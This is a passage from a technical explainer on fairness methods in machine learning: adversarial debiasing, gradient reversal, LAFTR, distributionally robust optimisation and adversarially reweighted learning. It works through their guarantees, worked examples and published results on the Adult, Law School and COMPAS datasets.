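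The projection is a multiple of $g_A$, so the full rule is equivalent to an unprojected step whose weight on the adversary adjusts automatically. Here an unprojected step with $\alpha = 2.2$ would be identical. The adjustment can also lower the weight, and then it does harm. If the task gradient were $(-2, 1)$, learning the task would already make the group harder to guess. The unprojected step would lower the task loss by 0.54 and raise the adversary's loss by 0.22. The full rule would lower the task loss by only 0.14 and raise the adversary's loss by only 0.02, because the projection removes the part of the step that serves both goals.

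The projection matters most when accurate predictions reveal the group. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, give the example of data in which most members of one group have a negative label. They compared the two rules on Adult and on altered copies of it with a stronger correlation between sex and income. The projected rule always brought the positive rates of women and men closer together. However, they set $\alpha$ to $0.1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ in their training comparisons, so it had fallen to 0.01 by step 100. The unprojected rule is close to ERM when the weight is that small, so the comparison gives little evidence of how it would perform with a larger one.

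A larger weight can work without the projection. In *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018) dropped the projection and set $\alpha$ to 1 for a predictor of reoffending trained on the Broward County COMPAS data. Adding the adversary to the same network reduced the gap between Black and white defendants from 0.21 to 0.02 in the share labelled high risk, from 0.15 to 0.01 in false positive rates, and from 0.27 to 0.02 in false negative rates. AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.70. These figures come from one test set and a model chosen after tuning that put fairness first, so they don't show how often the simpler rule succeeds.

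### What the guarantee requires

The first part of the theoretical case for the method is that if an optimal adversary does no better than chance, the predictor is fair. An optimal adversary that receives only the score $\hat Y$ has loss $H(A \mid \hat Y)$, the uncertainty about the group that remains once the score is known. This loss equals $H(A)$ only if the score and the group are independent, which is demographic parity, and is lower otherwise. For equalized odds, the same argument compares $H(A \mid \hat Y, Y)$ with $H(A \mid Y)$.

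This part of the argument is sound, but the two groups' rates of positive predictions can differ widely even when the adversary's loss is only slightly better than chance. The Adult test set is one third women, so $H(A)$ is 0.636. Before debiasing, Zhang and colleagues' classifier predicted a high income for 8.2 percent of women and 25.4 percent of men. An optimal adversary given only those yes-or-no predictions would have a loss of 0.613, so a gap of 17 percentage points lowers the loss by just 0.023. The adversary's accuracy would stay at 66.7 percent, because men are the majority among people with either prediction and its best guess would always be "man".

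The second part is that training leads to a predictor whose score gives the adversary no advantage. Zhang and colleagues prove this under three main assumptions: the adversary's loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the adversary's parameters and concave in the predictor's, some setting of the predictor gives everyone the same output, and both models converge. At convergence the adversary can't lower its loss, so the loss is no higher than if it ignored the score. The predictor can't raise that loss by moving towards the constant output, so the loss is no lower either, which means the score doesn't help the adversary.

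Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks mostly violate the shape assumption. It fails even in one of the simplest cases, where the predictor's output is a weighted sum of the features and the adversary is a logistic regression on that output. The adversary's loss is then convex in the predictor's weights, but the assumption requires it to be concave.

The proof also assumes that training converges. The game $V = xy$ in the first section has the required shape, yet simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from its solution. The update rule also doesn't keep the predictor at a fair solution. When the predictor is fair and the adversary has learned to ignore the score, $g_A$ is zero and only the task gradient remains, so the next step moves back towards the ERM solution unless the fair predictor also minimises the task loss. Training can still hover near a fair predictor, or stop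 there because the learning rate has shrunk.

Celis and Keswani note that a convergence guarantee was missing and prove one for the projected rule, assuming smooth gradients and a concave adversarial objective. In their formulation, however, the predictor and the adversary both increase that objective. In adversarial debiasing one increases it and the other decreases it, so the proof does not cover that case.

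The remaining assumption is that the adversary is strong enough. An adversary that detects only linear relationships can guarantee only that the score has no linear relationship with the group, which for two groups means equal average scores. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.6, nobody in group A passes and half of group B does. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) makes the same objection to methods that penalise only the difference in averages.

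Zhang and colleagues designed their adversary for Adult with this in mind. It first sharpens the score by a learned amount, so that it can detect differences in decisions as well as in averages. At the extreme, every score above one half becomes 1 and every score below becomes 0. It then feeds the sharpened score $s$ into a logistic regression on $s$, $sy$ and $s(1-y)$, where $y$ is the true label. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversary this simple is enough for any predictor, however complex, when the label and the protected attribute are both categories. But the formula has no term for the label alone. When $s$ is 0, all three inputs are 0 and the adversary makes the same guess whatever the label, so it is not the optimal adversary that the guarantee assumes.

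*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) states the general risk that a stronger adversary may still recover group information after a model is trained against a weak one.

### The Adult experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset with a logistic regression predictor, sex as the protected attribute and equalized odds as the target. Their early runs often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, so they raised $\alpha$ during training (a later section covers such schedules). Overall accuracy on the 16,281 people in the test set was 86.0 percent for a model trained without debiasing and 84.5 percent for one trained with it. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

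| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| False negative rate | 44.9 | 44.6 | 36.7 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy | 92.9 | 89.4 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Share predicted to be high earners | 8.2 | 11.8 | 25.4 | 21.9 |
| Share of positive predictions that are correct | 73.0 | 51.1 | 74.7 | 77.5 |

The gaps in both error rates nearly closed. Among high earners, men's error rate rose and women's barely fell, which is the levelling down described in the previous section. Among low earners, women had more false positives and men had 164 fewer. This change favors women if a positive prediction leads to a loan offer, but favors men if it leads to a tax audit.

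The model made 249 more mistakes after debiasing, and 191 of them were about women, who make up a third of the test set. A prediction that someone was a high earner also became much less reliable for women. Before debiasing, about three in four of these positive predictions were correct for either sex. Afterwards, 51 percent were correct for women and 78 percent for men. Equalized odds allows this gap because it compares people who have the same true label, not people who have the same prediction.

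Neither remaining gap is statistically significant ($p = 0.25$ for false positives and 0.62 for false negatives). For false negatives, the result is weak evidence of equality because the test set contains only 590 high-earning women. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in the women's favor to 5 points in the men's. Only one debiased model was trained, so it is also unknown how much the result would vary between training runs.

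### Gradient reversal

Many later systems leave out the projection and use a gradient-reversal layer, which combines both models in one ordinary network. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues developed the layer in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) for domain adaptation, where a model learns from one source of data and has to work on another. Their adversary guessed which source an example came from, while in fair classification it guesses the group. *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (2018) describes the resulting network as a shared trunk that splits into two branches, one for the label and one for the protected attribute.

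The reversal layer sits between the trunk and the attribute branch. In the forward pass it does nothing. In the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by a negative number:

$$R(h) = h, \qquad \frac{dR}{dh} = -\lambda I$$

Here $h$ is the trunk's output, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reversal. Training uses ordinary gradient descent on the sum of the two branches' losses. The attribute branch is above the reversal layer, so it receives the normal gradient and gets better at predicting the group. The trunk is below the layer and receives the attribute branch's gradient reversed, so it learns features that make the group harder to predict. A single backward pass updates the trunk and both branches, without alternating steps.

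With the gradients from the worked example and $\lambda = 0.2$, the trunk's combined gradient is $(2,1) - 0.2(1,0) = (1.8, 1)$. This unprojected step lowers the adversary's loss, which would rise only if $\lambda$ exceeded 2. The projection needs the two gradients separate, but they have already merged by the time they pass down through the trunk, so the layer can't easily include it.

Implementations differ in where they put $\lambda$, so published values are not directly comparable. Beutel and colleagues put it inside the reversal layer, as does *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), so it scales only the gradient that reaches the trunk. Ganin and colleagues multiply the adversary's whole loss by $\lambda$ and let the layer flip the sign. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*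 (2026) does the same for a model that scores job applicants. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the whole loss by a $\lambda$ of 0.1 also makes the adversary learn at a tenth of the speed, so a setting meant to apply gentle pressure to the trunk also weakens the adversary.

An adversary on a hidden layer has a harder task than one on the output. The output is a single number, so a simple model can extract most of what it reveals, but a hidden layer may hold hundreds of numbers, which the layers above it can combine in complicated ways. Ganin and colleagues therefore require that the adversary be able to represent every function that the label branch can. Otherwise the label branch could use group information that the adversary cannot detect. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a newly trained classifier could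 still recover supposedly removed attributes after gradient reversal, and names limited adversary capacity as one possible cause.

### LAFTR and the internal representation

An adversary on the output protects only one set of predictions. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) wanted to make future classifiers fair as well. They imagine a data owner who sells representations of people to a company that will train its own classifiers on them. The owner's encoder should make those classifiers fair whether the company is indifferent to fairness or discriminates on purpose.

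Their method, LAFTR, trains an encoder $f$, a classifier $g$ and an adversary $h$, where $g$ and $h$ both receive the representation $f(X)$:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\max_{h}\;\; L_C\big(g(f(X)),\, Y\big) + \gamma\, L_{Adv}\big(h(f(X)),\, A\big)$$

$L_C$ is the classification loss, $\gamma$ sets the weight on fairness, and $L_{Adv}$ measures the adversary's success, so the adversary raises it and the encoder lowers it. The two sides alternate gradient steps. An optional decoder helps the representation keep information for other tasks. For equalized odds and equal opportunity, the adversary also receives the true label.

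For demographic parity, LAFTR scores the adversary by adding the share of group 0 it identifies correctly to the same share for group 1, then subtracting 1. Each group counts equally, whatever its size. With the Adult classifier before debiasing, an adversary that guesses "man" for every positive prediction and "woman" for every negative one identifies 25.4 percent of men and 91.8 percent of women. Its score is $0.254 + 0.918 - 1 = 0.172$, which is exactly the classifier's parity gap. Its ordinary accuracy is only 48 percent, lower than that of an adversary that always guesses "man". Equal weighting corrects for unequal group sizes in the loss, much as Beutel and colleagues' balanced samples corrected for them in the data.

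The example also shows how to prove LAFTR's guarantee. An adversary can copy the decisions of any classifier trained on the representation and use them as guesses about the group, and its score will then equal that classifier's parity gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as high, so if it scores 0.05, no classifier that uses the representation can have a parity gap above 0.05. Madras and colleagues prove a similar bound for equalized odds, with the gap defined as the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates.

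Madras and colleagues note that when an adversary receives only the classifier's yes-or-no decision, its best possible score is the parity gap, so training against it is equivalent to adding that gap to the loss as a penalty. An output adversary offers more than this penalty only when it receives the classifier's continuous score, because it can then respond to differences at any threshold.

LAFTR's bound depends on the best possible adversary, which training only approximates. A weak adversary makes the representation look safer than it is. Madras and colleagues warn that their loss, which uses absolute differences, can be hard to optimise by gradient descent, and attribute some uneven results to unstable training. *FairITR* (2026), which applies a hidden-layer adversary to rules for assigning patients to treatments, likewise proves independence from the protected attribute only at the global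 optimum.

A bound estimated on limited training data can also be too low for new people, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. They train the encoder first, then train a separate adversary against the finished encoder. They use data that neither model has trained on to compute an upper confidence limit on the parity gap. If the limit exceeds the user's tolerance, the procedure returns no model. The limit accounts for sampling error but still assumes a nearly optimal adversary.

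When a single classifier will be used for a single decision, the output is usually the better place to attach the adversary. Wadsworth and colleagues tried both and found that the hidden-layer version was less stable, needed more tuning and was no more powerful. Removing group information from the whole representation can also reduce accuracy more than parity requires, as Parikh and colleagues showed on Dutch census data. LAFTR makes more sense when other people will reuse the representation for purposes its producer can't foresee. In Madras and colleagues' transfer tests on health insurance data, it gave the fairest predictions on seven of ten new tasks, while an adversary limited to the output did little better than a simple fairness penalty.

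## Training against an adversary that reweights the examples

Adversarial debiasing needs the protected attribute for at least some of its training data, but adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) does not. Lahoti and colleagues derived ARL from max-min fairness with known groups, then replaced the groups with something computed from features and labels alone.

### Max-min fairness as a game over weights

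Accuracy and AUC, like yes-or-no decisions, provide no gradient, so training substitutes low loss for high utility. With $L_s(\theta)$ for the average loss in group $s$, max-min fairness becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{s} \; L_s(\theta)$$

Giving each group a weight $\lambda_s$, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1, turns this into a game:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda} \; \sum_s \lambda_s L_s(\theta)$$

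Both problems have the same solution because a weighted average of the group losses can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when that group has all the weight.

The first section's example has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B. Model 1 errs on 5 percent of A and 40 percent of B, and model 2 errs on 8 percent of A and 15 percent of B. If group B has weight $\lambda$ and group A has weight $1-\lambda$, the weighted losses are $0.05 + 0.35\lambda$ for model 1 and $0.08 + 0.07\lambda$ for model 2. ERM in effect fixes $\lambda$ at B's share of the data, 0.1, where model 1 has a slightly lower loss. Model 2 has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.107. An adversary free to choose $\lambda$ would put all the weight on B, making the loss 0.40 for model 1 and 0.15 for model 2.

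When the groups are known, the trainer simply shifts weight towards those with higher losses after each update of the predictor, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Without known groups, the weights have to go on individual examples. An adversary that could set these weights freely would put all the weight on the example with the highest loss, which may well be a data-entry error. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prevents this by limiting how unequal the weights can be, while ARL limits which patterns of weights the adversary can produce.

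### DRO follows the largest losses

Hashimoto and colleagues applied DRO to fairness without group labels. The user supplies only $\alpha$, the size of the smallest group to protect as a share of the data. For a given predictor with losses $\ell_i$, DRO considers the worst weighting within a limit $r$:

$$\max_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \ge 0,\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i = 1,\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2 \le r$$

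The adversary can put all the weight on a group with share $\alpha$ by giving each member a weight of $1/\alpha$ and everyone else 0. The average squared deviation from 1 is then $1/\alpha - 1$, which is 9 for a 10 percent group and less for larger groups. If the limit $r$ is at least 9, the worst-case loss is therefore guaranteed to be at least as high as the loss of any group that makes up at least 10 percent of the data, including groups nobody has thought of.

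The published method uses a larger limit, $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is 81 for a 10 percent group. The guarantee still holds, but a limit of 81 also lets the adversary put all the weight on the worst 1.2 percent of examples.

DRO needs no second model. In practice, the trainer picks a threshold $\eta$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(\ell_i - \eta,\; 0)^2$$

Examples with a loss below $\eta$ get no weight, and each remaining example is weighted in proportion to how far its loss exceeds $\eta$. Hashimoto and colleagues used $\eta = 0.95$ in one simulation. With that value, an example whose recorded label received a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.303, which exceeds $\eta$ by 1.353. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.605 and the excess is 3.655, so the example gets 2.7 times the weight. A mislabeled example can therefore get a large weight when the model confidently predicts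 the correct label, because the recorded label then has a low probability.

The method worked well in Hashimoto and colleagues' own tests. In their simulation of users who leave a service after errors, the smaller group's accuracy collapsed under ERM after about 300 rounds in most runs, but stayed near 80 percent under DRO. They also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and had 1,000 crowdworkers type tweets with them. In simulations based on the workers' answers, median satisfaction for African-American English was 4.0 out of 5 with DRO and 3.7 with ERM, and 85 percent of users would keep using the system with DRO, compared with 70 percent with ERM. Satisfaction for Standard American English was slightly lower with DRO.

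They also caution that high-loss noise can easily resemble a minority group, so noisy data loosen the bound substantially. They consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the groups that DRO implicitly protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Errors that a simple function can pick out

ARL takes its restriction from computational identifiability. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) considers a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying. These scores are calibrated for the group as a whole, but they harm its creditworthy members. Protecting every conceivable subgroup would require nearly perfect predictions, which a limited sample can't support. The paper therefore requires calibrated scores for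 every sufficiently large subgroup that some function in a chosen class can identify. The class might contain all combinations of four attributes, or all small decision trees.

A richer class protects more subgroups but requires more data and computing time. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that their training algorithm achieves the promised calibration. ARL uses their notion of an identifiable subgroup, but not their algorithm or proof.

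In ARL, a group is computationally identifiable if the function class contains a function $f(x, y)$ that equals 1 for the group's members and 0 for everyone else. The function takes the true label as well as the features as input, so it can pick out either "people without a degree" or "high earners without a degree". The adversary is a trainable version of such a function, with outputs between 0 and 1.

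Lahoti and colleagues illustrate the difference between ARL and DRO with a scatter plot of orange and green points, where colour is the hidden group. A straight line could separate positives from negatives within either colour, but the best single line for both makes most of its mistakes on green points. Those mistakes cluster at the bottom of the plot among points with a positive label, so a simple rule can find them without using colour. No simple rule covers the mislabelled points, which are scattered across the whole plot. DRO would weight both kinds of error according to their losses, whereas ARL's adversary can raise the weight of the cluster much more easily than that of the scattered points.

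### The objective and the weight formula

Let $\ell_i$ be the predictor's cross-entropy loss on example $i$, and $f_i$ the adversary's output for that example's features and label. ARL solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_\phi \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, \ell_i, \qquad \lambda_i = 1 + \frac{n f_i}{f_1 + \cdots + f_n}$$

Lahoti and colleagues give a reason for each constraint in the formula:

- The weights must have an upper limit. Otherwise the adversary could raise the total loss forever by scaling every weight up.
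- No weight may be negative, because the predictor would then gain by getting that example wrong, which makes training unstable.
- No weight may fall to zero, so that every example keeps contributing. The added 1 ensures this.
- Dividing by the sum of the outputs keeps the weights on a fixed scale across the dataset or batch and prevents exploding gradients.

An adversary might output 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 for a batch of four examples. These sum to 1, so the weights are $1 + 4(0.1) = 1.4$ for the first three examples and $1 + 4(0.7) = 3.8$ for the last. The losses below are invented for illustration.

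| | Loss | Adversary's output | Weight | Share of total weight | Share under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples 1 to 3, each | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 17.5% | 25% |
| Example 4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 47.5% | 25% |

The weights depend only on the ratios between the outputs, so outputs of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.07 would produce the same weights. If all four outputs were equal, every weight would be 2, and training would be the same as ERM with the loss doubled.

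The weights always average 2, because the added 1 contributes an average of 1 and the rescaled outputs contribute another. Splitting the objective the same way shows what the predictor minimises. Write $p_i$ for example $i$'s share of the adversary's total output. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda_i \ell_i \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i \;+\; \sum_i p_i\, \ell_i$$

The first term is the ERM loss (0.65 in the batch above), and the second is the loss under the adversary's own weighting (1.64). Half of the total weight therefore stays evenly spread whatever the adversary does. This means the adversary can't put all the weight on regions of significant error, although Lahoti and colleagues write that a perfect one would. If an adversary picked out exactly the 100 members of group B among 1,000 people, each would have a weight of 11 and everyone else a weight of 1, so B's share of the total would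 rise from 10 to 55 percent. ARL is thus a compromise between average and worst-case performance, which may help explain why it often reduces overall accuracy only slightly.

The average weight of 2 also makes each training step larger. Under plain gradient descent, doubling the loss doubles the gradient, so ARL with a learning rate of 0.1 moves about as far as ERM with a learning rate of 0.2. A comparison at equal learning rates therefore mixes the effect of reweighting with the effect of larger steps. Halving all the weights removes this difference. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel it without halving, because they divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size.

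### The models and the training loop

In the original experiments, the predictor has two hidden layers with 64 and 32 units. The adversary is only a linear model: a weighted sum of the features and the label, which an S-shaped curve maps to the range from 0 to 1. Lahoti and colleagues write that any differentiable model would do, but that the linear one performed best on these small datasets. Training alternates between the two:

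1. Draw a batch of examples with features and true labels. The batch contains no protected attribute.
2. Run the predictor on the features and compute the loss of each example separately.
3. Run the adversary on the features and labels to get an output for each example.
4. Turn the outputs into weights with the formula above, using the sum over the batch.
5. Hold the weights fixed and update the predictor to lower the weighted loss.
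6. Hold the predictor fixed and update the adversary to raise the weighted loss.
7. Repeat with a new batch. At the end, discard the adversary and keep the predictor.

Differentiating the weighted loss with respect to one of the adversary's outputs $f_j$ shows where step 6 pushes:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial f_j}\sum_i \lambda_i \ell_i \;=\; \frac{n}{\sum_i f_i}\Big(\ell_j - \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i\Big)$$

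The update pushes an example's output up if its loss exceeds the adversary's current weighted average loss, and down if it doesn't. In the batch of four, that average is 1.64, so the update pushes example 4's output up and the others down. But the adversary can't adjust the four outputs independently, because it has only one coefficient per feature and one for the label. Raising the output for one person also raises it for everyone who resembles that person.

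A linear adversary also can't raise the weights of positives in one group and negatives in another while leaving everyone else's weights low, because it adds the label's contribution to the features' contribution. If the predictor wrongly rejected women and wrongly approved men, the adversary could not single out both kinds of mistake. A hidden layer would remove this limit, but it would also make it easier for the adversary to pick out individual outliers.

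### Results on three datasets

Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with ERM and DRO on Adult, Law School and COMPAS. The protected groups were Black and white people, women and men, and the four combinations of race and sex. They trained on 70 percent of each dataset, tested on the rest, and tuned every method for overall AUC without using group information. They also tuned a second version of DRO by its inventors' procedure. To offset the adversary's extra capacity, they gave the other methods more hidden units. The AUC figures below are averages over ten runs.

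| Dataset | Method | Overall | Worst group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ERM | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| | DRO, original tuning | 0.874 | 0.843 | 0.891 |
| | DRO, tuned for AUC | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.933 |
| | ARL | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.942 |
| Law School | ERM | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
| | DRO, original tuning | 0.662 | 0.638 | 0.677 |
| | DRO, tuned for AUC | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
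| | ARL | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | ERM | 0.748 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
| | DRO, original tuning | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| | DRO, tuned for AUC | 0.699 | 0.616 | 0.704 |
| | ARL | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.785 |

ARL raised overall AUC by about one percentage point on Adult and Law School, and raised the worst group's AUC by 1.4 points on Adult and 0.8 on Law School. On COMPAS, it lowered overall AUC by 0.5 points and the worst group's by 1.6. Lahoti and colleagues report no notable difference from ERM on COMPAS, but the worst group lost slightly more there than it gained on Adult. The drop in overall AUC on COMPAS is also about three and a half times its standard error, so random variation between runs doesn't easily explain it.

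On Adult, AUC for women rose from 0.882 under ERM to 0.930 under ARL, while AUC for men rose from 0.882 to 0.885. Black women, the smallest group, gained the most, from 0.875 to 0.942. White men gained only 0.002 and had the lowest AUC of any group under ARL, at 0.881. The worst-group AUC improved by more than 0.002 mainly because ERM's results for Black women varied widely between runs and were sometimes very low.

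DRO did worse than ERM on Law School and COMPAS under both ways of tuning, and on Adult it did much better when tuned for AUC. These comparisons provide little evidence of how DRO performs in the setting it was designed for. Hashimoto and colleagues designed it for services such as speech recognition, and two of the three tasks here, predicting bar passage and reoffending, are close to the admissions and criminal-justice uses they warned against.

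Two features of the tuning could also favor ARL. The ten runs differ only in their random starting parameters, so the spread between them doesn't show how much the results depend on which people were in the test set. The tuning also chose from learning rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 2 and 5. If the optimiser was sensitive to the scale of the loss, ARL could reach effective rates such as 0.02 and 0.2 that ERM could not. A separate section covers later re-tests against carefully tuned ERM.

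### Fixed weights and penalties on the gap

Reweighting has a much simpler form in which the trainer computes the weights once, before training. Inverse probability weighting gives each example the weight $1/p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is its group's share of the data, so every group has the same total weight. A second version uses $1/p(s, y)$, where $p(s, y)$ is the share of people with the same group and label. In the Adult test set from the previous sections, high-earning women make up 3.6 percent of people and low-earning men 47 percent, so this version would give them weights of 28 and 2.1.

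A related formula, $P(s)P(y)/P(s,y)$, gives each combination of group and label the total weight it would have if group and label were independent. Each high-earning woman would then get a weight of 2.2 and each high-earning man 0.8. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* still used this formula as its reweighting baseline in September 2026. All these versions require the protected attribute.

Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with both versions of inverse probability weighting and with MinDiff, which adds a penalty to the loss when a predictor's scores differ between groups. They used MinDiff to aim for equal opportunity. Its developers wanted an alternative to an adversary, for reasons given in the next section. Each cell gives the overall, worst-group and smallest-group AUC.

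| Method | Adult | Law School | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.898 / 0.867 / 0.875 | 0.813 / 0.790 / 0.824 | 0.748 / 0.674 / 0.774 |
| Weights by group | 0.897 / 0.876 / 0.883 | 0.794 / 0.772 / 0.775 | 0.744 / 0.679 / 0.759 |
| Weights by group and label | 0.897 / 0.877 / 0.932 | 0.799 / 0.784 / 0.785 | 0.727 / 0.678 / 0.764 |
| MinDiff | 0.847 / 0.835 / 0.863 | 0.826 / 0.805 / 0.840 | 0.730 / 0.645 / 0.748 |
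| ARL | 0.907 / 0.881 / 0.942 | 0.823 / 0.798 / 0.832 | 0.743 / 0.658 / 0.785 |

ARL beat both kinds of fixed weight on Adult and Law School without using the protected attribute. On COMPAS, the worst group's AUC was about two points higher with fixed weights than with ARL. MinDiff was slightly better than ARL on Law School and clearly worse on Adult and COMPAS, but it does not target AUC as ARL does. With MinDiff, false positive rates still differed by 0.02 to 0.05 by sex and 0.01 to 0.19 by race. Lahoti and colleagues do not report these gaps for ARL.

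Adding the label to the fixed weights raised the AUC for Black women on Adult from 0.883 to 0.932, most of the way to ARL's 0.942. Much of ARL's advantage on Adult may therefore come from giving more weight to high earners, who are rare, rather than from finding disadvantaged people. Training with weights of $1/p(y)$, which depend only on the label, would test this. Like ARL, these weights need no group data, but the paper doesn't include them.

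### What the adversary learned

The learned weights on Adult support the same reading. They cluster near 1 and near 4. Low earners whom the predictor classified correctly have weights near 1. Misclassified people have high weights, as intended, but so do high earners whom the predictor classified correctly. Since the weights average 2, about a third of the examples must be in the upper cluster, and high earners alone are 23 percent of the data.

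Lahoti and colleagues regard this correction for class imbalance as a useful side effect. They also varied the share of high earners among women in the training data. When that share was 10 percent, high-earning women had a much higher average weight than low-earning women. As high earners became more common, their weights fell and those of low earners rose. They argue that this adjustment explains why ARL improves overall AUC as well as the AUC of disadvantaged groups.

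Another experiment changed what the adversary could see. Each cell again gives the overall, worst-group and smallest-group AUC.

| Adversary's input | Adult | Law School | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.900 / 0.875 / 0.879 | 0.820 / 0.799 / 0.846 | 0.747 / 0.675 / 0.768 |
| Group and label | 0.907 / 0.882 / 0.907 | 0.824 / 0.801 / 0.845 | 0.747 / 0.681 / 0.771 |
| Features, label and group | 0.907 / 0.881 / 0.932 | 0.826 / 0.808 / 0.838 | 0.748 / 0.673 / 0.778 |
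| Features and label (standard ARL) | 0.907 / 0.881 / 0.942 | 0.823 / 0.798 / 0.832 | 0.743 / 0.658 / 0.785 |

On Adult, the standard adversary did at least as well as one that was given the group. On COMPAS, an adversary given the group and the label raised the worst group's AUC from ERM's 0.674 to 0.681, while the standard one lowered it to 0.658. Reweighting can therefore work on COMPAS, and the standard version probably fails there at least partly because the features reveal too little about the groups. A team that has the protected attribute for its training data has reason to give it to the adversary.

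### Noisy labels

ARL and DRO both raise the weight of examples that the predictor gets wrong, and neither distinguishes a wrong prediction from a wrong label. Lahoti and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping a random share of Adult's training labels and measuring AUC for women on a clean test set, with DRO's minimum group size set to 0.2. Both methods got worse as more labels were flipped. They performed about equally well until 20 percent of the labels were wrong, after which DRO deteriorated sharply.

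Random label flips can harm ARL even though no simple function of the features can predict them. The adversary also receives the label as input, and the label helps predict which examples are mislabeled. If 23 percent of people are high earners and a random 20 percent of all labels flip, 46 percent of recorded high earners are really low earners. Among recorded low earners, only 7 percent have a wrong label. An adversary that raises the weight of recorded high earners therefore emphasizes the class with by far the most errors.

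Label errors in practice are often less random than these flips, so the flips don't test how ARL handles systematic errors. Arrest labels such as those in COMPAS can misstate who offends in ways that correlate with address and race. A simple function can pick out the region where such errors occur, and ARL's adversary finds regions of that kind most easily. It would then give those examples more weight, which would train the predictor to reproduce the biased labels more closely.

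In a separate test, Lahoti and colleagues varied the share of women in the training data from 10 to 90 percent. ARL had a higher AUC for women than ERM or DRO at every share.

### Objections and replies

The NeurIPS reviewers of Lahoti and colleagues' 2020 paper raised several of these problems. One wanted theoretical guarantees. In a reply that NeurIPS published, Lahoti and colleagues conceded that DRO is certain to address any group above its minimum size, while ARL helps only groups that its adversary can identify. They added that DRO's guarantee is less valuable than it sounds, because DRO fails when outliers exceed the minimum size. That is a fair criticism of DRO, but it doesn't give ARL a guarantee. Even for identifiable groups, there is no proof that alternating gradient steps will find them or that the predictor will then improve on them.

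Another reviewer asked whether a more complex adversary would just pick out outliers, and whether this was why the linear one had worked best. In their reply, the researchers accepted the concern and promised experiments on how the adversary's complexity affects the regions it finds. The published paper mentions the risk but does not report these experiments. The researchers also suggested plotting the distribution of the learned weights. A few extreme weights on isolated examples would suggest that the adversary is fitting noise.

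The sharpest disagreement was over the method's failure to identify race in COMPAS. A reviewer found this surprising, because prior records and arrests are known to reflect race, and worrying, because a method that fails there may also fail in many applications where fairness matters most. The meta-review called an explanation "of critical importance". Lahoti and colleagues answered that the demographic signals in the data are too weak to predict groups well, but acknowledged that they had not studied the question formally. They also suggested in the paper that noisy labels were a possible cause. The results with an adversary that sees the group favor the weak-signal explanation but don't rule out noisy labels.

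The same reviewer asked how anyone could know whether the identifiable groups include the protected ones. The authors suggested using domain knowledge, such as the fact that photographs show skin tone, and checking whether members of a protected group receive higher weights on a small validation set with group labels. This check is easy, and a team should run it before using ARL. If the average weights of a protected group and everyone else are nearly the same, the adversary is not singling out that group.

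### Later reweighting methods

Several later methods change how the adversary chooses its weights. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) makes the adversary a generative model, which assigns a probability to every possible example. Training keeps these probabilities close to the real data distribution so that the adversary can't concentrate on unrealistic cases. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) is closer to ARL. Its adversary can be any trainable function that outputs the ratio between an example's probability under the worst-case distribution and its probability under the training distribution. A renormalisation step keeps the weights in range. The method tolerated noise better than versions of DRO without a second model, and updating both models simultaneously was essential. Its main drawback is the second model's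 added computation.

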